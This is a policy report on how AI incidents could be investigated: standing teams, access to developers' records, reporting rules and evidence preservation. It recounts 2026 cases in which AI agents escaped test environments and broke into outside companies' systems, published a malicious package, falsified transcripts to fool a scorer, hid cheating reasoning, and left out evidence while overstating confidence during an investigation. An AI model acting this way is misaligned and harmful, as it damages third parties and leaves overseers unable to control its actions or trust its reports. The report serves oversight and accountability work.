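# Investigating AI incidents: standing teams, access to proprietary systems, and rights of inspection

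## What an AI incident investigation is and who holds the evidence

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into how an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why it did it, and what would prevent it from happening again. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting such information about accidents. For AI, these systems are only beginning to emerge, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). A difficulty particular to AI is that the developer, the organisation that trains a model, often also runs it on its own computers, and most of the evidence stays there.

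Definitions of an AI incident often start from the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) describe an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Under the notes to the definition, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and a system can cause an incident while it is still in development. One example of an incident is a $25.6 million financial scam carried out with the help of general-purpose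 AI, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes among recent high-profile cases.

A near miss is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as AI hazards, a category that also includes risks that have not yet produced any event, such as a flaw in a system's design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a typical near miss. The company, which develops the Claude models, found that models being tested had used faulty settings in the environments meant to contain them, but no system outside those environments was harmed.

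Reporting an incident and investigating it are separate jobs. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria for an incident report, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare cases. They note that policymakers may need further guidelines to obtain information about causes from people with privileged access. An investigation begins with seeking that information, and finding the cause can be difficult even for insiders. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering to its users. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may together have caused it.

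### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning that each could take a long series of actions on a computer by itself to complete a task. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, but they were trying to pass the test and had reasoned that the company might hold material that would help.

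Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents but said that the company did not know which model powered them. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July. After an alert in its research systems, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named two of its own models as the source, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it later described as a research prototype never meant for release.

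Under the OECD definition, this was an incident, not a near miss. The agents copied private code and data. Hugging Face also had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials, which counts as harm to property.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had left an internet connection open when both believed it was closed, so the models did not need to break out.

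### The records an investigator needs

*Activity logs* record all inputs to and outputs from an AI system and its parts, with times and identifiers. Hugging Face, as the victim of an intrusion, had a similar log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which it used to rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the agents had touched. Such a log can show what happened in great detail, but it gives much less information about why.

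An investigator can find a model's reasoning in the *transcript*, which records the inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs of one model run. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing transcripts. The most revealing part is often the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. In one of the Anthropic cases, a model published a malicious software package on a public site. Early in its chain of thought, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that everything around it was a simulation. A log would have recorded the upload but not the model's mistaken belief.

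The same kind of evidence changed the account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first stated that the models were going after the test's solutions. The research organisation METR read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI's invitation and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Chains of thought can mislead investigators, however. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour.

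*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training. Together with the software that runs them, they make up the model. A transcript shows what a model did on one occasion, but someone who can run the weights can put the model back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves the same way. After the July incident, OpenAI locked down the weights of the prototype and closely related models, which kept them out of ordinary research use.

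*Deployment data* is information on how, where, by whom and in which version a model is being used. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available in July 2026, so its part in the break-in gave customers reason to worry. OpenAI responded with deployment data, saying that the copies under test ran with reduced safeguards, unlike the commercial version, and that only a small number of staff used the prototype.

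### Four kinds of inquiry

Several inquiries can follow one incident, and they may examine the same records for different ends.

| Inquiry | Who conducts it | Purpose | What it can end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own review | The developer, often with hired advisers | Stop the damage, find the fault, prevent a repeat | Repairs, new procedures, a public report if the developer chooses |
| Independent safety investigation | People outside the developer's control | Find causes and prevent a repeat | Findings and recommendations, without penalties |
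| Enforcement investigation | A regulator or other authority | Decide whether someone broke a regulatory law | Fines, orders, or no action |
| Criminal investigation | Police and prosecutors | Decide whether someone committed a crime | Charges and a trial, or no action |

The Hugging Face incident has led to at least the first steps of all four. OpenAI's own review produced a 37-page report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. An inquiry is not independent just because outsiders take part. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, but retained it as an expert to assist its lawyers, so CrowdStrike's work is part of the company's own review.

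Enforcement has moved more slowly. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. By early December it was planning formal proceedings that could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's task is narrower than an accident investigator's, because it has to decide whether the companies failed in their duties under the EU's AI Act. That may not require a complete explanation of why the agents behaved as they did.

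The public knows least about the criminal side. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. A criminal case would raise a difficult question about intent, since software carried out the break-in and OpenAI maintains that it was unintended.

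An investigation's purpose affects what people are willing to tell investigators. An engineer who admits to a safety investigator that she dismissed a warning may help prevent the next incident, but the same admission to a regulator may lead to a fine for her employer, whose lawyers will have advised her with that in mind. Aviation separates accident investigation from punishment for this reason. That separation is far less settled in AI, so a developer that opens its records to a safety investigator has reason to ask who else will eventually read them.

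### Three ways for an outsider to get in

An outside investigator needs a basis for entering a developer's premises or seeing its data. One basis is agreement, where the developer invites the investigator and the two settle the terms. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI by agreement, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. Agreement can be quick and can give access to material that no law yet obliges a developer to hand over, but the developer can decline or offer less than the investigator wants.

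A statute may remove a developer's choice about whether to cooperate by letting an authority demand documents, question staff or enter premises, and punish a refusal. In the United States, the usual instrument is the subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. An authority can use these powers only within its jurisdiction and for the purposes set out in the law. Bloomberg's report gives an example of the limit on purposes. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and the agents that got out in 2026 were in internal tests at the time. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

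The remaining basis for access is a treaty, in which states consent in advance to inspection by outsiders. Treaties matter most where a government owns or controls the AI system, because one state's courts cannot easily compel another state to open it to investigators. The precedents come from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, member states admit international inspectors to chemical plants on their territory.

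An investigation's purpose is independent of the authority it rests on. A safety investigation may rest on an invitation, as METR's did, or on statute, as in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas but cannot punish.

### When the developer is both witness and subject

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack on its own systems from its log, but it could not identify the model or read the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI, the company whose containment had failed, held those records. In the weeks after 21 July, everyone else had to wait for what OpenAI decided to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing the company for details, and that it had promised a technical report without giving a date. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. Forlini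 noted that outsiders still did not know when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible, or whether models beyond the two it had named were involved.

OpenAI eventually published a long account, in which it admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even an honest developer has a conflict of interest, because it decides which records to search and how much to release while its reputation, and possibly its legal liability, depend on the findings. It may also have good reasons to withhold material, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting a victim or itself. Anthropic, for example, said that it could not at first release most of its transcripts because it had to protect the organisations its models had entered.

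Public sources do little to fill such gaps. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so it can record only what the press has already reported. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing incident databases depend on voluntary contributions and usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought.

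Other parties sometimes hold some of the evidence. The firm that supplied Anthropic's test environment is conducting its own investigation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported the unauthorised actions that a Claude model took on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. But a victim may have nothing to contribute, because it may not know about the intrusion. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude models entered, and neither had noticed.

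## How a standing investigation team is set up in advance

Members of a *standing team* are appointed and trained, and their terms of access are set, before anything goes wrong. Transport accident investigators have worked this way for decades. No such team was in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour afterwards, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

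### How the NTSB launches an investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. For major accidents it sends a "go team" of specialists, who serve on a rota and must be reachable 24 hours a day while on duty, according to the NTSB. They keep their tools and protective gear ready, but most don't pack a suitcase in advance because the next accident could be in Florida or Alaska.

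When the NTSB learns of a major accident, it quickly decides how large a response it needs and picks investigators with the relevant specialities. According to its guide for companies, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, the team then flies out from Washington and opens a command post near the scene, usually in a hotel. The *investigator-in-charge*, a senior career employee who runs the inquiry, leads an organisational meeting, where the NTSB names the outside organisations that will take part and divides the work among groups.

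Each group is headed by an NTSB investigator and covers one subject, such as engines, air traffic control, weather or human performance. The human performance group looks at fatigue, training, workload and the design of equipment. The investigators hold a progress meeting every evening. Work at the scene typically lasts four to ten days, and some groups then continue elsewhere. The engine specialists, for example, may travel to the manufacturer to watch a teardown. The specialists who read the flight recorders work at headquarters from the start.

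Group members must review and sign a common set of field notes before they may leave the scene. Anyone who still disagrees with a passage signs anyway and writes the objection into the notes. This records disputes about the facts before the argument over causes begins.

A go team is small, with anywhere from three or four specialists to more than a dozen, according to an older NTSB page. But with outside participants, a major inquiry can grow to more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

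Keeping a standing team ready is expensive. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the NTSB asks for $145 million to fund the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus a one-off $42 million to move its headquarters. The agency had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, after retirements and a federal hiring freeze. It handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and assists with about 450 foreign ones. Pay and benefits make up most of its budget, at about $105 million of the $145 million total in the *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), compared with $3.4 million for travel.

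### The party system and TWA Flight 800

Most of the extra specialists in a large inquiry come from the *parties*, organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved in the accident and which can supply technical knowledge. They usually include the airline, the unions and the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes the arrangement as a way for a small agency to stretch its resources. This arrangement also gives a manufacturer early warning of a fault it may need to fix in other aircraft.

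The companies take part on strict conditions. Each representative must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, under which a party may not withhold relevant information and the agency can expel a party that damages the investigation. The agency bars lawyers, and anyone representing insurers or claimants, from taking part. Representatives need the investigator-in-charge's approval to share what they learn with colleagues outside the inquiry. Each party also names a coordinator senior enough to answer requests with little need for higher approval.

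Parties help establish the facts, but only the NTSB analyses them and decides the probable cause. A company can submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public record.

The best-known failure of this system came after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. *Boeing 747-100*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, records that the NTSB eventually traced the explosion to fuel vapour in the centre wing tank. Early in the inquiry, the NTSB asked Boeing for anything it had on heating in those tanks, and Boeing's civilian aircraft division replied that it had no test data.

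Boeing's military division studied overheating centre fuel tanks in 1980, for the Air Force's version of the 747. The GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the study came to light. A Boeing librarian found it during a clear-out in December 1997, and the military division passed it to the Air Force. NTSB staff first heard of it at an Air Force meeting in March 1999. They received the whole study only in June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

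The evidence suggests that Boeing missed the study through a poor search, though critics have described the company as withholding it. Boeing officials admitted to the GAO that the company should have found the study and handed it over in 1996, and blamed human error. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked for the GAO inquiry, said investigators found no evidence of a conspiracy to withhold it (quoted in Boeing, 1999). The NTSB's leaders still thought having the study in 1996 would have saved valuable time and resources. Boeing had also told them the tank could not heat beyond a certain level, and backed away from that claim only after both sides ran tests.

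An AI developer could make the same mistake in good faith. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own models in the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators therefore need a contact who can order a search across the whole company, and a way to test what the company tells them.

*Safety in the Skies*, a study the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances despite its built-in conflicts of interest. It works partly because the NTSB's own experts lead the groups. An AI team that borrowed the party system without enough staff of its own would depend on the developer for the analysis as well as the facts.

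### Three other designs

The United Nations keeps a roster of experts and laboratories, rather than a standing team, to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General can open an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates back to a 1987 General Assembly resolution. Member states nominate the experts and laboratories, and the UN's disarmament office keeps the list and arranges training. The experts stay in their ordinary jobs until they are called.

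The mechanism sent out no missions between 1992 and 2013, when it was used in Syria. A team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus, with the Syrian government's consent, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. The UN published the team's findings on 16 September. A roster costs little when it isn't being used, which helps to explain why this one was kept for two decades without a mission. But Sellström's team came from the world's chemical weapons inspectorate and the World Health Organization, both of which have permanent staff. For an AI incident, a roster could add specialists to a core of full-time investigators, but it would be a weak substitute for them.

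The Netherlands has one permanent board, the Dutch Safety Board, that investigates plane crashes, shipping accidents, and failures in industry and health care. It has worked under its own statute since 2005, and its remit is broad enough that it could take up software without waiting for a new law. In 2012 it reported on the hacking of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and in 2021 on a flaw in software from the American company Citrix that had exposed many Dutch organisations to attack. A country with a board of this kind could start on AI incidents by hiring a few specialists. But neither of those inquiries required running a frontier model or reading thousands of transcripts, so the board would still have to build most of the technical skill.

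The US Cyber Safety Review Board, whose subject was closest to AI, lasted only three years. It began work in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were officials and private-sector security experts who served part-time and had no subpoena power. Its April 2024 report examined how hackers linked to China stole US officials' email through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. During the review, Microsoft corrected its public account of how the hackers might have obtained a crucial key.

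In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The board's report on Microsoft is good evidence that part-time experts without legal powers can criticise a large company that cooperates with them. But the board had no statute of its own, so the department could dismiss all its members with a memo. The NTSB is much better protected because Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation by law in 1974, and only Congress can abolish it.

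### What an AI team has to settle beforehand

Some of this practice carries over to AI directly. Other items on the list come from trouble that AI evaluators ran into during 2026.

- Mandate: The team needs to know which incidents it takes, whether it can start without an invitation, and who receives its findings. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes, argue that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB.

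- Skills: An AI team's groups would cover activity logs, transcripts, experiments on the model, its training history, security and staff interviews. Training history may be the hardest to staff. METR proposed in July 2026 that investigators should try to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that encouraged it, as The Decoder reported, and few people outside the frontier developers have managed such runs.

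- Conflicts of interest: The rules should cover shares, former employers, other contracts and donors. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor working inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The rules should also say who chooses the investigators, since OpenAI can approve individual members of several of the outside teams it announced in November.

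- Clearances: A security clearance can take months to obtain. If an incident touches government systems, at least a few members must already hold one.

- Confidentiality terms: Each developer and the team can agree on a standard text in advance, and each investigator can sign it on joining. The NTSB's rules offer a model for part of it, because they oblige companies to mark commercially sensitive and export-controlled records when they hand them over.

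- Secure computers: A team that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and run up substantial usage on it. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an access point left open by mistake. METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

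- Computing budget: The three researchers at OpenAI had far too much material to read themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. A team with its own computing budget could have a different developer's model check the results.

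- Contacts: Every developer should name a coordinator and a deputy who answer at night and can demand records from any division. That would have helped in the TWA case, where the relevant study lay in a part of Boeing that the NTSB was not dealing with.

- Exercises: The team could stage a mock incident with each developer and time how long the transcripts take to arrive. There are precedents for working together outside a crisis. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers looked for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

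- Funding: A team needs steady money for quiet years and a reserve for a large case. The NTSB's budget has a separate line for an emergency fund, although the agency asked for no new money for it in fiscal 2026.

The conflict-of-interest rules will be difficult to write because almost everyone with the right skills has some tie to a frontier developer. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* explains that METR takes no money from the companies but uses free computing credits from them. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a blogger's claim, which Protos had not checked, that some of METR's philanthropic money can be traced to a donor with a stake in Anthropic. METR says it has a written policy of avoiding conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. A total ban on ties would leave almost nobody to appoint, so for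 most ties it is more workable to have investigators disclose them and stand aside from particular cases. But a standing team can forbid investigators outright from holding shares in the company under investigation.

### An example roster for one incident

The table below shows a hypothetical team for investigating an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, with about 1,300 long transcripts to review.

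| Job | People | Working days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator-in-charge | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Activity logs and network records | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Transcripts and chains of thought | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Running and testing the models | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Training history | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Staff interviews and company decisions | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Secure computers and data handling | 1 | 60 | 60 |
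| Confidentiality terms and redaction | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Contact with victims and the public | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | | 600 |

The inquiry would last about 12 weeks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a review of similar length, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's July proposal accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggested that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The team members handling logs, transcripts and interviews could aim to publish those facts after about ten days, roughly as long as an NTSB team stays at the scene.

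By comparison, the researchers who went into OpenAI had 18 person-days on site. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that they concentrated on the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not review how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or determine when the company learned what its agents were doing. In the example roster, the two people on interviews and company decisions would cover those questions, and the four transcript readers would each read about eight transcripts a day. Reading the same number of transcripts in 18 person-days would mean more than 70 per person each day, so the researchers had little choice but to use AI for much of the reading.

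### How many investigators there are today

METR, the outside group with the most experience of this work, is small. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in the spring of 2026. The most recent figure, about 35, comes from an interview its chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave to Business Insider. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays her account that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

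The example roster would be much harder to staff than to fund. Six hundred person-days is less than three years of one person's work, so even at METR's highest advertised salary the pay would come to about $1.4 million. But a duty rota with two full crews would need 34 people, nearly METR's entire staff, and they already have other work. Six of METR's staff have had desks, company laptops and employee-level access at Anthropic since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is also investigating the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and has agreed to do a new assessment at OpenAI.

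The six METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic are the closest thing yet to a standing team, because they will know the company's systems before the next incident. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But the researchers cover only one developer, and they are there because it invited them.

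Frontier developers compete for the people a standing investigation team would recruit. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim says AI companies have been hiring away outside experts, including economists and philosophers who had studied AI at universities. He suggests that access to the technology may attract them even more than the pay. If so, a standing team with real access to the technology would offer recruits something a university cannot.

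Government institutes have larger teams, but their main job is to test models. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It started in 2024 with up to $10 million from Congress, about a fifteenth of the NTSB's annual budget. These institutes also rely partly on the same outsiders. METR is a partner of the UK institute and also gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. If two serious incidents happened in the same month, several governments might call the same few dozen people.

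### Whether AI changes too fast for a permanent body

One objection to a permanent board is that its knowledge would soon be out of date. METR's best-known test, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete, shows how quickly this can happen. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's estimate for the model then ranged from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to be very informative. If the main test used by a specialist group with high salaries can fall behind this quickly, a government agency with a hiring freeze could do worse. In some areas, there is no method to learn yet. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers at OpenAI, wrote that the field lacks good approaches for understanding what many agents are doing when they work together.

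Accident investigators have faced a milder form of this problem. When RAND's study appeared, the Los Angeles Times (1999) observed that investigators had once explained many crashes by finding broken parts in the debris, but that computers and electronics had made causes harder to find. The NTSB kept the same rota and party system as aircraft changed, and it now asks Congress for money to train its staff in automation and AI. Much of what a standing team prepares, such as signed terms, a coordinator's phone number and a ban on company lawyers at progress meetings, does not depend on the current generation of models. Company engineers who join an inquiry as party representatives also bring current knowledge.

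The NTSB's history also shows that a permanent body can fall behind. According to Salon (1999), the director of RAND's study told Congress in 1999 that the agency's staff were working 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40% of its most experienced employees reported doing no training. An AI board with that workload would fall behind the technology much faster than an aviation board.

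The objection is therefore a good reason to staff an AI board differently from the NTSB, with shorter appointments, regular exchanges with research groups and protected time for training, but a weaker reason not to have a board. A team put together after an incident faces the same new technology and has to learn the developer's systems during the inquiry. At OpenAI, the researchers made some of their main findings only after the company supplied more complete data, and they had six days on site to discover what was missing.

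## What starts an investigation and how evidence is preserved

A standing team can start investigating only after someone reports an incident, and it can use only the records the developer has kept. In 2026, neither reports nor records were guaranteed. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but let the test continue. Anthropic found one intrusion more than six months after it happened.

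### Rules that wait for harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, any of four events counts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
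- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

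New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same list. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as a common template.

Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. Under this definition, if someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

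Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. Nobody was injured, and rebuilding machines and replacing credentials probably cost far less than $1 billion. The only remaining ground would be deception. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, to experiment with fooling the test's scoring system. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception probably would not apply. But OpenAI could argue that a few small falsifications did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

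### Rules that act earlier

Some events are dangerous enough to justify action before anyone can confirm harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose three such events: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals model weights, or a developer loses control of a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

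Their argument for acting early rests on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Theft of model weights fits these conditions well, because the developer may see the weights leave but cannot see what the thief does with them. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by asking Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

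Gomez and colleagues blame missed incidents on four patterns, one of which is waiting for harm to occur. Harm can also go unnoticed when rules require each incident to be assessed alone. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour, and each image might look minor on its own. EU rules avoid this problem by requiring banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule would have grouped Anthropic's intrusions together, because they all began in tests from one supplier in which an internet connection had been left open by mistake.

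Other thresholds are hard to use in practice. The EU's AI Act treats a violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but a developer cannot easily detect such a violation in its own data. California's thresholds are easy to measure but very high. Gomez and colleagues note that a cyber breach affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological harm would fall far below California's thresholds.

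The remaining pattern is harm with no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that starts an investigation after a single event would either never apply to this kind of harm or apply permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

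The researchers tested their own eight-part framework on ten incidents they had selected. It gave five the highest alert and two a lower one, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers classed as a near miss. An accident investigator might well want to examine that plot, but the framework is for deciding whether countries need to coordinate a response, which is a higher bar than whether someone should look for causes. The test is better evidence of gaps in existing rules than of how many false alarms an earlier trigger would produce.

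False alarms could be a serious problem. When Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which is too many for any team to open an inquiry into each one. The whole search found four incidents of comparable severity.

Two thresholds would be more practical. The lower one would require the developer to save its records, which is a small burden if the alarm is false, and the higher one would bring in the investigators. OpenAI is developing internal triggers that would suit the lower threshold, such as attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Weight theft, loss of control and unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would justify calling in the investigators.

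### Reporting deadlines

Deadlines for reporting an AI incident to a government range from two to 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains when that period begins. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

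| Rule | Applies | Deadline for first report | Clock starts when the developer | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts to support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
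| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Has facts to support a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | To companies that sign | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | EU AI Office |

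All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code lists theft of model weights among the breaches with a five-day deadline, while the state definitions cover such theft only if someone is hurt.

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If these rules had all applied, its first report would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

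When the reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts. The Next Web points out that every such reporting duty begins only when a company knows about the incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. A developer that rarely searches its records will therefore have fewer incidents to report. Under New York's "reasonable belief" wording, a company cannot wait for certainty, but it does not have to search for incidents.

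### Why a report does not start an inquiry

A developer can meet its reporting duty without any investigator seeing a log. On New York's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state office must review the reports and may pass them to other agencies, but the New York State Senate's text does not require it to investigate. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar role. Both states will publish anonymised totals each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

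In the United States, every civil aviation accident automatically triggers an NTSB investigation. An AI investigation team would need something similar, such as receiving each incident report on the day the developer files it and having the authority to open a case itself.

The state reporting rules also don't require a developer to preserve evidence. California and Illinois require companies to keep for five years any material they redact from their published safety documents, but this requirement doesn't cover activity logs. A developer could report an incident on time while its systems continued to delete the relevant records.

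### The first three days

The following schedule deals first with the evidence that disappears fastest. It starts when somebody suspects an incident, before anyone has confirmed one.

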